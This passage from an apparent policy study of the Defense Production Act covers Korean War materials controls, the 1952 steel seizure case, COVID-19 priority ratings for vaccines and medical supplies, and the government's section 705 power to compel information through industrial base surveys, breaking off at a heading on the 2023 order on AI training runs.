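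Laboratories in the nuclear weapons program had more help getting materials. The Atomic Energy Commission's Santa Fe office, which oversaw the Los Alamos laboratory, set up a special branch in spring 1951 to run its part of the controls. The branch obtained NPA directives for the office's projects, located scarce materials and followed up on late deliveries. University laboratories without a defense sponsor had no comparable staff to do this for them.

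There is little evidence on how well Order M-71 worked. The Department of Commerce listed laboratories among the subjects covered by M-orders, but its annual report does not record how many used the quotas, how many asked for more or how often the NPA agreed. Physics Today described the order when it was new, before anyone could have judged its results. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that the order was a way to get metal to researchers and did not dictate what they studied.

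The government came closer to controlling research itself in a dispute over color television. In October 1951, the Office of Defense Mobilization stopped the broadcaster CBS from mass-producing color sets because it had concluded that work on color television was occupying scientists and technicians whom the defense effort badly needed. It let the research continue because the research also had defense uses.

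### The steel seizure of 1952

The best-known court ruling on a president's emergency powers over industry, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), also concerned steel. The major steel companies would not agree to a wage increase unless the government let them raise prices. An industry could generally get higher price ceilings only if its earnings, relative to its net worth, fell below 85 percent of their level in its three best years from 1946 to 1949. The government applied that standard and refused the companies' requests.

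On April 8, 1952, hours before a planned strike, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize and run the steel mills. The Controlled Materials Plan could only allocate the steel that the mills produced, so it could not make up for production lost to a strike.

Truman's lawyers justified taking the mills under the president's general constitutional powers, not the Act. The priority and allocation powers in Title I gave the government control over orders and supplies, but no right to take over a company. Title II, which was still in force, let the government requisition equipment and acquire land and buildings through condemnation proceedings in court. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions for using this power, which it called "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Truman also did not use the Selective Service Act, which let the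 government seize plants that failed to fill certain defense orders, or the Taft-Hartley Act, under which a court could have delayed the strike.

The Supreme Court ruled against the seizure on June 2, by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, held that the president's authority had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. The government returned the mills the same day. The steelworkers then went on strike for about seven weeks, and arms deliveries fell by a quarter.

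The six justices in the majority disagreed on some points. Justice Tom Clark thought a president might be able to act alone in a grave emergency if Congress had set no procedure for it, but that Truman had to follow the procedures Congress had set for this kind of crisis. Justice Robert Jackson argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress has decided. Later courts have often used Jackson's approach.

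Under *Youngstown*, an emergency does not by itself entitle the president to take over a research company's laboratory. Title II lapsed in 1953, so the government would need that authority from another law. The ruling is much less useful to a company resisting a valid order under Title I, because the president would be acting with Congress's approval. The company would have to argue that the order exceeded what Title I allows, and the Court did not decide how far the allocation power extends.

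### Little use since 1953

After the Korean War, the government replaced the Controlled Materials Plan with the Defense Materials System, a smaller program for defense production. The government did not bring back general control of civilian metals even in 1973 and early 1974, during what GAO, the congressional audit agency, called the most serious shortages since the Korean War. Some federal programs of vital national interest ran late because they could not get steel, aluminum or electronic components. GAO's 1978 report on a new system of priorities and allocations for energy projects also included one official's view that the government should use that authority sparingly.

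The main exceptions are recent. The Trump and Biden administrations both made the section 101(b) findings for supplies needed against COVID-19, and in 2020 the government used allocation to restrict exports of some protective equipment. In 2022 Biden authorized the health secretary to control the distribution of infant formula ingredients in the civilian market. All of these actions were much smaller in scale than the Korean War system, in which manufacturers across the economy needed an allotment every quarter.

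Courts have therefore had few chances to interpret the allocation power. Baker (2021) writes in *A DPA for the 21st Century* that there has been surprisingly little litigation under the Act, apart from disputes over foreign investment, and that most of the leading cases date from the 1950s. Baker, the former judge who doubts that companies must accept orders for new products, regards allocation as an extraordinary tool that might suit a war or a moment when another country gained a decisive lead in AI.

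It is unclear how much civilian disruption counts as "appreciable hardship", and how closely a judge would examine a president's finding of such hardship. The power to allocate facilities would also be difficult to apply to research in practice. Officials in 1951 could divide steel because a ton was worth much the same to any factory that used the same grade. Officials have no similar experience of dividing up a laboratory's time, whose value depends on its particular people and equipment.

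## Priority orders on drug and vaccine makers during COVID-19

Federal agencies used the Act more widely for medical purposes during the COVID-19 pandemic than ever before, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). Bown's *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (2022) notes that most vaccine developers, drug manufacturers and even officials at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) barely knew the priority rules.

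President Trump declared a national emergency on March 13, 2020. Later that month, Executive Order 13909 authorized the health secretary to set nationwide priorities and allocations for all health and medical resources needed against the virus. Two more orders dealt with hoarding and extended powers under the Act to the Department of Homeland Security. The pandemic counted as national defense because it fell under emergency preparedness, though a 2026 bill would put more emphasis on public health, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

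HHS had the authority but little practice in using it. Only three of 20 contracting officers had worked with Title I, and there had been no formal training, according to GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2020). Participants in HHS's 2019 pandemic exercise were unsure how the Act applied to medical shortages, and HHS had not acted on the exercise's recommendations when the COVID-19 pandemic began.

### Ventilators and respirators

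On March 27, Trump directed the health secretary to use the Act to make General Motors accept and prioritize orders for ventilators. General Motors did not normally make ventilators, but it was already preparing to build a model designed by Ventec Life Systems. HHS's contract with General Motors was initially worth $476.1 million. Ford worked with General Electric on a similar contract. HHS ordered roughly 181,000 ventilators under nine rated contracts and expected these two partnerships to supply nearly 80,000 of them. It later reduced two of the nine contracts because demand had fallen.

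3M already made the N95 respirators that the government wanted. HHS placed a $172.9 million rated order with the company on March 26. A week later Trump told the homeland security secretary to obtain respirators from 3M's subsidiaries as well. Bown writes that the administration used the Act to compel 3M to send the United States 167 million respirators from its Chinese factories. Ratings have no legal force in China, but 3M has its headquarters in Minnesota, so the government could pressure the parent company. FEMA placed six rated orders with 3M between April and August, worth $104.3 million in total.

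By the end of September 2020, agencies had put ratings on 25 contracts for medical supplies, initially worth about $3.3 billion. So many companies had ratings that they began competing with each other for materials. More than ten were trying to buy meltblown fabric, a filter material used in both ventilators and respirators, at the same time. Ratings could not solve that problem, so HHS officials helped the companies find other suppliers and other ways of making the fabric.

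### Export limits on protective equipment

The government also used its allocation power, which it had rarely done. On April 3, 2020, Trump issued a memorandum on reserving scarce medical resources for domestic use. A week later FEMA published an allocation order that stopped companies from exporting certain protective equipment without the agency's approval. FEMA could allow the export, return the shipment to the domestic market or buy it under a rated order. It exempted some shipments on April 21 and issued a revised rule in August, which was to last until December 31.

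The order covered even goods that a private seller had agreed to sell to a private buyer abroad. It is hard to tell how much equipment the order kept in the country. In early September, FEMA still had open requests from state, local, tribal and territorial governments for more than 2.7 million medical N95 respirators, 15.8 million surgical masks and 149.3 million nitrile gloves. Export limits could do little to fill the glove requests because the United States imported nearly all of its gloves.

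The government mostly had to pay to get more equipment made. By September 2021 the Defense Department had put about $3.1 billion into 60 projects to expand domestic production of medical supplies, although only six, worth about $200 million, formally used the Act. Monthly U.S. production of N95 respirators rose from about 46 million in March 2020 to 281 million by May 2021. Manufacturers' own investments account for some of that increase.

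### Ratings for vaccines, treatments and tests

From the summer of 2020, agencies used ratings less for protective equipment and more for vaccines, treatments and tests. GAO's count of 73 rated contracts and orders shows the change:

| What the rating covered | March–September 2020 | October 2020–September 2021 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respirators, ventilators and similar supplies | 25 | 0 | 25 |
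| Vaccine supplies, such as vials, syringes and manufacturing equipment | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Vaccines and treatments | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| Tests | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Total | 43 | 30 | 73 |

At first, people outside the agencies could not easily count the rated contracts. The federal procurement database had no field for priority ratings, and only four of the first 25 rated supply contracts mentioned one. Journalists at KHN, a health news service, had to combine the database with news releases and contracts that a nonprofit had obtained, and found at least 23 vaccine-related contracts that used the Act (Fortune, 2021). In July 2021, after GAO recommended better reporting, the government set up a page to collect the information.

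Six vaccine developers eventually held DO ratings. The buyer in 2020 was Operation Warp Speed, a joint program of HHS and the Defense Department. Bown gives the main contracts:

| Developer | Main 2020 contract | Value | DO rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novavax | July 6 | $1.6 billion | September 10, 2020 |
| Pfizer | July 21 | $1.95 billion | December 22, 2020, in a second contract |
| Sanofi | July 30 | $2.04 billion | 2020 |
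| Johnson & Johnson | August 5 | $1.0 billion | September 21, 2020 |
| Moderna | August 11 | $1.53 billion | September 8, 2020 |
| AstraZeneca | October 28 | $1.2 billion | October 28, 2020 |

Novavax, Johnson & Johnson and Moderna signed large contracts and received their ratings between four and ten weeks later, in amendments that added no money. The ratings therefore helped the companies get supplies for work they had already agreed to do, rather than forcing them to take it on.

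### What a rating did for a vaccine developer

Vaccine makers needed large amounts of specialized material, much of it from a handful of suppliers. Many grow cells in bioreactors, large tanks that often have disposable plastic liners. They also need filters to purify the product and glass vials to hold it. A DO rating moved a developer's orders for these supplies ahead of unrated orders.

The value of a priority order depended on how scarce the item was. In May 2021, an executive at ABEC, which makes bioreactors and the bags that line them, said the company's own lead time for bags was 16 to 18 weeks, but many customers reported waits of 10 to 12 months. With waits that long, a priority order could save a developer much of a year.

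A developer also needed special permission from HHS for production equipment. In February 2021 the Biden administration extended Pfizer's rating to filling pumps and tangential flow filtration units, which purify a liquid by passing it across a membrane. According to the law firm WilmerHale's client note *COVID-19* (2021), the administration's supply coordinator said a shortage of both was limiting Pfizer's production.

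Pfizer at first refused a rated contract. It made the vaccine in its own plants and took no federal money to develop it, so in July 2020 it agreed only to sell the government 100 million doses if regulators authorized them. Pfizer then ran short of materials, which Bown thinks may have happened because the other five developers had priority. It asked for a rating that fall, but officials worried that its orders would compete with other vaccine makers' orders, according to press reports summarized in FreightWaves' *US removes Defense Production Act ratings for some vaccines* (2021). Pfizer received the rating on December 22, eleven days after its vaccine became the first to win emergency authorization in the United States.

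Most company representatives who spoke to GAO said that ratings helped them get supplies faster, and vaccine makers said the ratings kept their supply of materials steady. These companies all benefited from the policy, and GAO warns that its sample does not represent the whole industry. By the end of February 2021, Moderna had supplied the government with 55 million doses from American plants, and Pfizer, which had no rating for most of 2020, had supplied 48 million. These figures don't show whether the ratings helped, because Pfizer had far more manufacturing experience than Moderna, which had never sold a product before.

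Six developers had the same DO rating, so officials often had to ration supplies themselves. The chief executive of MilliporeSigma, a major supplier, described almost daily contact with "colonels and majors" about who should get what. They had to choose before anyone knew which vaccines would work. By the end of 2021, U.S. regulators had not authorized the AstraZeneca, Novavax or Sanofi vaccines, so some of the supplies secured through ratings went into vaccines that Americans did not receive.

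### Who had to wait

The best-documented harm was to people with thyroid eye disease, which can cause bulging eyes and double vision. Tepezza was the only drug American regulators had approved for it. Horizon Therapeutics, which sells Tepezza, relied on a contractor, Catalent, to put the drug into vials. In December 2020, Horizon announced that it had lost production slots guaranteed by its contract with Catalent because the government had ordered Catalent to put COVID-19 vaccines first. S&P Global identified the vaccine as Moderna's.

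About 2,000 patients may have gone without Tepezza for more than four months, according to CIDRAP's *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption*. One patient, Vicki Grant, had received six of eight doses when supplies ran out. By the end of March 2021 her vision was blurring again and she had stopped driving on freeways. Supplies resumed in April, after regulators allowed Horizon to make the drug on a larger scale.

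The order also delayed research. Horizon Therapeutics planned to put off two clinical trials of Tepezza until the second quarter of 2021 because it could not run them without the drug, though no official had ordered it to stop any research. One trial was in long-term thyroid eye disease and the other in a form of scleroderma, which hardens the skin.

Bown writes that nobody knows how many other contracts companies broke to fill rated orders. In early 2021, Johnson & Johnson's vaccine division warned that giving ratings to several vaccine makers could restrict supplies for other lifesaving medicines and lead companies to stockpile materials they did not need. According to GAO's *COVID-19 Vaccines*, federal vaccine officials similarly told the agency that ratings were beginning to crowd out producers of other medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine. Their evidence carries some weight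 because both the company and the officials had reasons to defend the system.

Foreign vaccine makers complained most loudly. After the White House publicized Pfizer's new priority in February 2021, the heads of the Serum Institute of India, CureVac and Biological E. accused the United States of banning exports of raw materials (Bown and Bollyky 2021, *The Real Vaccine Procurement Problem*). Adar Poonawalla, who runs the Serum Institute, asked the United States on Twitter to "lift the embargo of raw material exports". French President Emmanuel Macron made a similar accusation.

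### Did ratings or demand cause the shortages?

A priority rating on a U.S. order for vaccine ingredients could delay a foreign order if the supplier was short of stock, even though the United States did not ban exports of those ingredients.

Suppose a supplier can make 100 bioreactor bags a month, and customers want 60 under rated orders and 80 under unrated ones. Demand exceeds supply by 40 bags with or without the ratings. If the supplier shared its output in proportion to demand, the rated customers would get about 43 bags and the unrated customers about 57. With the ratings, the rated customers get all 60 and the unrated customers get 40, so the ratings move about 17 bags from unrated customers to rated ones.

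HHS acknowledged that the Act had disrupted supply chains, but said the main cause of the shortages was a worldwide effort to make vaccines for more than 7 billion people with existing factories. Even plants making COVID-19 vaccines had to wait for supplies. GAO reported in February 2021 that one such plant was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for items that had once shipped within a week. Fires, storms and other accidents made the shortages worse. Hurricanes and ice storms in Texas and Louisiana, for example, severely limited production of the resin used in syringes.

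Bown also thinks that scarcity was the main problem. He and Chris Rogers, an analyst at S&P Global Market Intelligence, found that American suppliers' shipments to the Serum Institute were rising while the ratings were in force. ABEC, which supplied the institute with bioreactors, said the Act had "little to no impact" on its business. The rise in shipments is good evidence against an embargo but weaker evidence that the ratings caused no delay, because shipments can rise and still fall short of what a factory needs.

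The case against the ratings is strongest where a specific buyer lost a production slot, as Horizon did. The Serum Institute's complaint is harder to judge because suppliers' order books were private. "We don't know what got deprioritized," Bown told FreightWaves. He added that companies facing shortages tended to assume the Act was to blame.

Ratings may also have made shortages last longer. Bown argues that the ban on charging extra for rated orders may have weakened suppliers' incentive to build new capacity. Suppliers could still raise prices for everyone, however, and some did expand. MilliporeSigma invested about $70 million to double its production capacity by the end of 2021. Bown preferred that the government pay more suppliers to expand, as it did in October 2020 with a rated contract worth about $32 million for Cytiva, which makes bioreactors, mixing bags and the nutrients that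 cells grow in.

In June 2021 the government removed the ratings for AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi. The White House (2021) said the country had secured enough vaccine for all Americans, and that suppliers to these three companies could now decide which orders to fill first. Bown thinks the foreign complaints contributed to the decision. Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson kept their ratings.

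Novavax welcomed the change even though it lost its own priority. It made doses for the United States domestically and doses for other countries abroad, so a rating that helped its American plants could leave its foreign partners waiting. The practical effect may have been small, since Bown noted at the time that there was still "not enough to go around".

### Whether the government compelled research

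GAO's reviews and Bown's history of the vaccine contracts report no case in which the government used the Act to make a company begin, abandon or hand over research. Officials relied on money and negotiation instead. They funded some of the vaccine development at five of the six developers, including $472 million to Moderna in July 2020 for its final-stage trial. When Pfizer turned down a rated contract that month, the government bought its vaccine on ordinary terms.

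The order to General Motors came closest to making a company start something new. But General Motors was already planning to make ventilators and had a finished design to work from, so the order didn't test the limits of the government's power. 3M had to change where it sent its respirators, but it already made them.

The priority rules would have been a poor way to force a company to invent a vaccine. Bown reads HHS's version of the rules as compelling a company to supply no more of a product than it had supplied in the previous two years. In early 2020, that amount was zero for every COVID-19 vaccine. Bown adds that forcing companies to expand production in 2021 might have discouraged research on vaccines for new variants.

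The government got information from the developers through their contracts. Officials could station staff in the plants of every developer except Pfizer. They generally received manufacturing data such as batch records and quality results, but not the vaccine formulas or the know-how to use them. Five of the contracts also had an emergency clause, which Pfizer did not agree to. If a developer went bankrupt or chose to stop making its vaccine, and could not supply the doses it owed, it would have to license its formula and know-how so that another company could make the vaccine for the government. The clause did not apply if a developer merely had manufacturing problems, or if the government wanted a second company to make more of a successful vaccine.

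In March 2021, Merck agreed to help manufacture the vaccine of a rival, Johnson & Johnson, under a $269 million contract that invoked the Act. The administration negotiated the arrangement while Johnson & Johnson was struggling with production. Merck took seven months to begin filling vials, and the plant it converted to make the vaccine itself produced nothing in 2021.

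## The power to demand information and its use in industry surveys

In the vaccine program, officials got information from companies that had agreed in their contracts to provide it. Section 705 of the Act lets the government demand information even from companies that have no such agreement and do no government work. The Commerce Department uses it mainly for industrial base surveys, which are mandatory questionnaires about an industry or a technology. Section 705 also allows inspections and sworn testimony, and price inspectors used it during the Korean War to examine the books of private businesses.

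### What section 705 allows

The text, printed in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, entitles the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" from "any person". The president can require a person to:

- submit reports
- keep records, including records the person would not otherwise have made
- allow inspection of "books, records, and other writings, premises or property"
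- give sworn testimony

These powers would let an official visit a laboratory as well as send it questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Commerce Department's surveys. The Agriculture Department's rules provide for subpoenas, demands for information and inspections.

Under the survey rules, "any person" may include universities, charities and labor unions. The Bureau of Industry and Security also counts federal agencies. Baker points out that Commerce mentions academic institutions in its survey rules but not in its rules for priority orders. A university might use that difference to contest a priority order, although Baker thinks the Act's general definition would prevail.

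A demand must be "necessary or appropriate", in the president's discretion, to enforce or administer the Act. An agency could meet this test if it wanted to check whether a company had filled its rated orders or to find out who could make a scarce part. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power covers studies of how well American industry can support the national defense. That gave the surveys a clearer legal basis, but lawyers later disagreed about whether section 705 also covered regular reports from AI developers.

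Before an agency demands information, a competent official must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the agency must be sure that no federal or other responsible body already has adequate data. BIS reads the second requirement narrowly. In its 2015 survey rules, *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950*, it reserved the right to ask for information that another agency holds but has not made available to BIS.

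If someone ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. A person who willfully disobeys section 705 also faces up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, the same maximum penalties as under Title I. In 1992, Congress raised section 705's maximum fine from $1,000 to its current level. For a large company, contempt is probably the greater threat, because a court can keep imposing penalties until the company complies.

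People who receive a demand have some procedural protections. A company can keep its original documents at its usual place of business if it gives the government a certified copy or agrees with the government on what they contain. A witness under subpoena may bring a lawyer and make a record of the testimony. The original section also gave immunity from prosecution to witnesses who had to incriminate themselves, but Congress removed that protection in 1970.

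### Who may see the answers

Section 705 makes information confidential if the president deems it so or the person supplying it requests confidentiality. BIS treats every survey answer as confidential, so a company does not have to ask. An official who willfully discloses protected information faces the same maximum penalties as a company that willfully refuses to provide requested information.

The president can lift this protection by finding that secrecy is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". The Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS, now makes that decision. Neither the Act nor the survey rules require the under secretary to consult the company first.

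The confidentiality rule protects answers from the public more clearly than from other parts of the government. From 1953 to 1992, a separate paragraph in section 705 barred officials from giving unpublished records of the Office of Price Stabilization, the Korean War price agency, to most other federal agencies. The general rule has no such bar. In a 2019 filing, *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, BIS promised not to share answers with any "non-government entity" except in aggregate form. That promise does not stop BIS from sharing a research company's answers with the agency that requested the survey.

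### If the Act expires

The sunset clause covers section 705, but section 705 itself lets the president demand information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". A company could argue that the two-year extension would expire with the section. The government could reply that this reading would make the extension useless in the situation Congress wrote it for. The information power might therefore remain in force after a lapse, though a company would have reasonable grounds to challenge a new demand.

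Section 706 gives the government a firmer basis for acting on earlier refusals, because it preserves lawsuits and prosecutions over violations committed before the Act expired, even if the government brings them afterwards. A company that willfully refused a demand while the Act was in force could still be prosecuted during a lapse.

### Price inspectors and the courts

The Office of Price Stabilization enforced price ceilings during the Korean War, and some businesses went to court to keep its inspectors out. In *In re Bleichfeld Bag & Burlap Co* (1952), a federal judge in western New York upheld section 705 against a claim that it violated the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The company had refused to show its sales invoices to an inspector, arguing that he could have got the same information from other firms in the trade. The judge rejected this argument because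 only the company had a complete record of its own sales and the inspector had confirmed that no government agency held the data.

The federal appeals court for the western states ruled more fully in *Westside Ford, Inc. v. United States* (1953). In March 1952, officials spent about ten days examining the records of Westside Ford, a Seattle car dealer. When they asked to microfilm the records, the dealer refused any further access. The next day the price office issued a subpoena for documents on every new car the dealer had sold since December 19, 1950. A district court then ordered the dealer to let officials inspect and copy the records on its premises, and the appeals court upheld that order.

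The duty to define scope and purpose gave Westside Ford little protection. Before the investigation began, the local enforcement director had stated on a form that the aim was to check compliance with two regulations, which together contained all the price ceilings on new cars. The court accepted this broad definition because the rules were complex and officials could not know in advance how a dealer might have broken them. It also held that officials did not have to show the dealer the definition, reasoning that Congress had included the requirement to make officials think about what they were looking for, not to give the company notice.

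The Ninth Circuit also held that inspectors did not need probable cause to believe the dealer had broken the law, and that inconvenience was no reason to refuse. It applied a loose test of relevance. Westside Ford argued that its repair costs were irrelevant because the government controlled prices, not profits. The judges found this plausible but let officials see the records anyway, since they might reveal charges for work the dealer had never done. However, the court recognized that an order can violate the Fourth Amendment if it is too vague or seeks documents that have nothing to do with the inquiry.

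In *Wockner v. United States* (1954), the same court enforced an inspection of another Seattle car dealer's records almost a year after price controls had expired. Past violations could still be prosecuted, and section 705 was still in force, so the case doesn't settle what would happen if that section expired. The court also rejected the dealer's self-incrimination claim, because price regulations had required him to keep most if not all of the records.

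These rulings give agencies broad discretion, but they fit research less well than commerce. All three businesses sold goods at prices the government controlled, and the inspectors wanted ordinary sales records. By contrast, regulations under the Act usually do not require a laboratory to keep its notebooks and unpublished results. An agency would have to explain what part of the Act it needed them for. If it could, *Westside Ford* suggests that a court would not demand much precision.

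### How a survey works

The latest survey began in November 2026 and covers additive manufacturing, the industrial form of 3D printing. The Pentagon wants to know why companies find it slow and expensive to get printed parts approved for military use. They have to qualify the raw material, machine settings, software and finished part together, which can take years. BIS is surveying about 500 companies, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026).

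A survey normally starts with a request like this one from another agency, often because that agency has no legal power to make companies respond. BIS then defines the scope and purpose and checks for existing data. It tests a draft questionnaire on government and university experts and on companies in the industry. BIS and the requesting agency choose recipients likely to have relevant information, including firms several steps down the supply chain.

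The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) must approve the questionnaire under the Paperwork Reduction Act. BIS once sought a separate authorization for each survey, which could take a long time, but it now has a general clearance that allows faster review of individual surveys. BIS must renew this clearance periodically, and in 2025 the public had 60 days to comment, then another 30. Under the paperwork law, the government cannot penalize anyone for ignoring a covered survey unless the form carries a valid OMB control number.

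The general clearance may not fit research bodies well. A 2002 Federal Register notice listed nonprofit institutions among those that BIS's predecessor expected to survey. The notice *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base* (2025) lists only businesses and other for-profit organizations. The omission may be just a formality, since the survey rules clearly allow BIS to question universities. But a university that received a survey under this clearance could reasonably ask whether OMB had approved sending it to universities.

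BIS next sends each recipient a letter with a deadline. It began sending notices for the additive manufacturing survey on November 16, which was 25 days before the Act's expiry date. The survey covers spending on equipment, how heavily companies use their machines, where they get metal powder and how they connect their software. A typical BIS survey also covers staff, finances, customers, suppliers, and research and development. BIS usually asks for three years of past data and an estimate for one future year. Small firms can skip some questions.

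A company must answer the specific questions. If it gives only totals where BIS wants details, BIS treats the response as noncompliant and can send it back with a new deadline. A confidentiality agreement with a customer is no excuse, because the legal duty to respond overrides private contracts. BIS may exempt a company that:

- has no physical presence in the United States
- has no connection with the subject of the survey
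- closed more than 12 months ago
- has been in business for less than a year
- would find it impractical or unduly time-consuming to respond

A company can ask for more time, but the original deadline stands until BIS agrees to change it. If the company still does not respond, BIS can issue a subpoena and then go to court.

Finally, BIS combines the answers so that readers cannot identify individual companies, and writes a report. For additive manufacturing, the Pentagon and Commerce plan to turn the combined results into a joint strategy for approving printed parts more quickly. The usual times are:

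| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Public comment when BIS renews its general clearance | 60 days, then 30 days |
| Work needed to complete a questionnaire | 8 to 14 hours, 11 on average |
| Extension of the deadline | Usually no more than two weeks at a time |
| Whole process, from formal request to final report | 12 to 18 months |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the response deadline separately for each survey. Some surveys take much longer than 18 months. In June 2012, BIS began a large survey of the space industry with the Air Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs U.S. spy satellites. It published reports in September and December 2014, 27 and 30 months later. A survey of seven strategic materials for the Defense Logistics Agency was also slow. BIS prepared the survey's clearance statement, *Defense Industrial Base Assessment*, around the end of 2013,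 and published its findings on carbon fiber in fall 2015 and on titanium and rare earths in 2016.

### From bearings to biotechnology

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists more than 60 studies since 1986, though some are investigations of imports rather than industrial base surveys. Most cover established industries such as bearings, gears, forgings and shipbuilding. Between 1995 and 2013, BIS and its predecessors did four studies of cartridge and propellant actuated devices, which use small explosive charges for jobs such as firing an ejection seat. By contrast, Baker found in 2021 that BIS had not published an assessment of American AI since 1994. BIS has surveyed AI developers since Baker's finding.

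The Commerce Department's 1994 *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* shows how well a questionnaire can describe a research field. *US Commerce Department assesses the US artificial intelligence sector* (Charles, 1995) reports that the department released the study that August. The department surveyed both companies and universities. It carried out the study under two defense authorization laws, so the study is a precedent for surveying AI research but not necessarily for using section 705 to compel answers.

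Commerce was able to work out who did AI research and who paid for it. It put total spending at just over $200 million a year since 1990, of which the federal government provided about 75 percent. Five organizations did almost 40 percent of the research. The AI vendors that responded lost about $11 million on revenue of more than $224 million between 1989 and 1992.

The main gap in the study was research that companies such as AT&T, IBM and Intel paid for and carried out themselves. Commerce could not measure it and guessed that it came to between $50 million and $100 million a year, equal to between a quarter and a half of all the research it had counted. The study thus had good information about work the government was already funding, but not about the private research that a compulsory survey would be most useful for finding.

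Commerce's analysts wrongly predicted that private industry would "not come close" to replacing lost military funding for AI research. Most of the companies surveyed also said that the commercial sector would not pay for the research the field needed. Private companies now spend far more on AI research than the government did then or does now. The companies had an incentive to sound pessimistic, since those doing AI research got about 75 percent of their research funding from the government and wanted more. But they may have been sincere, because few people in 1994 foresaw how profitable AI would become.

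Commerce faced a more basic problem with biotechnology, because the government had no comprehensive statistics on the industry. The standard industry classification had no category for it, according to Times Higher Education's *U.S. Department of Commerce Announces Critical Technology Assessment of Biotechnology*. BIO, the industry's trade association, reported that Commerce mailed a compulsory questionnaire to nearly 3,200 companies in August 2002, after more than two years of discussion with biotechnology firms and others. The department estimated that a company would need five hours to complete it.

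The government had not fully agreed on what counted as biotechnology when it sent out the questionnaires. Minutes of one meeting suggest that the Commerce and Defense departments could not settle on a definition, according to The New Atlantis' *Biotechnology by the Numbers*. The questionnaire therefore asked companies about particular activities, such as genetic engineering, drug design and work with cells or tissue.

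An earlier survey had run into the same difficulty. Researchers for *Commercial Biotechnology*, a 1984 study for Congress, sent a questionnaire to 286 companies and got 133 responses, a rate of 47 percent. Of those, 38 came from companies that did not work in biotechnology. The researchers thought the response rate was too low to draw more than general conclusions about the industry's staffing needs.

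Commerce published its biotechnology report in November 2003, 15 months after mailing the questionnaire. Companies named regulation, access to capital and intellectual property as the most common barriers to growth, according to BioWorld. SSTI noted that 53 percent of respondents were developing technology they could license to others. Officials could learn from these results what companies worried about and how they hoped to make money, but less about which experiments were close to succeeding.

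The most contentious survey, sent to telecommunications companies in 2011, covered foreign-made equipment in their networks. BIS lists the finished assessment under 2012. Detailed answers could help someone attack the networks, so companies had to trust the government to store them safely as well as keep them from the public. Baker later suggested that Congress or the president might set cybersecurity standards for information that agencies collect under the Act.

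The episode also left some confusion about what section 705 allows. When BIS proposed its formal survey rules in 2015, a member of the public commented that the government had seized equipment from telecommunications companies in 2011 in connection with criminal charges. BIS replied that it does not seize property under the Act for that purpose. The only other comment was mostly about insurance law and did not address surveys. Companies that object to surveys therefore made little use of this chance to limit BIS's powers.

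### What a survey can learn about research in progress

A survey can give the government a reasonable picture of the resources behind research, because a laboratory usually knows how many scientists it employs, what it spends, what equipment it has and which suppliers it depends on. Because answering is compulsory, BIS can also get figures that companies would not give to a trade association or a private analyst. Baker thinks the government could use section 705 to follow AI research and forecast important advances.

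The present surveys would be hard to use for forecasting. Suppose an agency requests a survey in January 2027 and BIS sends it out in July. Companies would describe their work from 2024 to 2026 and estimate what they will do in 2027. If a laboratory made an unexpected discovery in August, just after returning its form, its answers would omit it. On BIS's usual schedule, the final report would follow between January and July 2028. BIS staff and the requesting agency could read individual answers sooner, but those answers still wouldn't mention the discovery.

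BIS tells companies that it understands any forecasts to be "speculative" and will use them only for aggregate statistics. Aggregating forecasts is a sensible way to estimate next year's demand for titanium, because one company's mistake may cancel out another's. It works badly for predicting a scientific breakthrough, which may happen at a single laboratory whose forecast could be lost in the average.

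Surveys also depend on companies' descriptions of themselves. A company official must certify that the answers are complete and correct to the best of their knowledge, and a willful failure to comply is a crime. These rules discourage lying about facts such as the number of employees, but they do much less to prevent optimistic or cautious answers about how close a project is to success, because BIS could rarely prove such answers false.

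Some research organizations may not receive a survey. BIS can only send one to organizations that it or the requesting agency has identified, and it may exempt any that have been in business for less than a year. This exemption makes sense for bearing makers, since a new company has little history to report, but in a fast-moving field a few researchers who have just left a large laboratory may be doing some of the most important work.

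BIS also has few people to check what companies tell it. In its 2019 filing, it budgeted for four staff working full time on surveys, with at most three assessments under way at once. It allowed for 28,000 questionnaires a year and, in its cost estimate, assumed a 75 percent response rate. Four people work about 8,320 hours a year, so they would have about 24 minutes for each of the 21,000 responses, including the time needed to design the questionnaires and write the reports.

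A smaller survey leaves more time to check each response. If BIS spent a third of the same staff's hours for a year on the 500 additive manufacturers, it would have about five and a half hours per company. That is enough to compare figures and call a company about something odd, but not to assess an unfamiliar research program in depth. The requesting agency can lend its own experts, so the quality of a survey may depend a good deal on whether that agency already understands the field.

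Most of these weaknesses come from the way BIS runs surveys, not from section 705 itself. The government could subpoena a single laboratory, question its scientists under oath or inspect its premises, if it first defined the inquiry and linked it to the Act. This could be much faster than a survey, but the government would still need people able to understand what the laboratory showed them.

More intrusive demands would also meet more resistance. When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he warned that in peacetime section 705 "would intrude inappropriately in the lives of Americans" who own or work in businesses. Baker expects similar objections if the government uses section 705 on commercial AI and social media companies, many of which have never been part of the defense industry. He wants the government to test the section's limits before an emergency. If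 people think it reaches too far, he would rather see Congress amend it than see companies fight it in court.

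## The 2023 order on AI training runs, from survey to revocation

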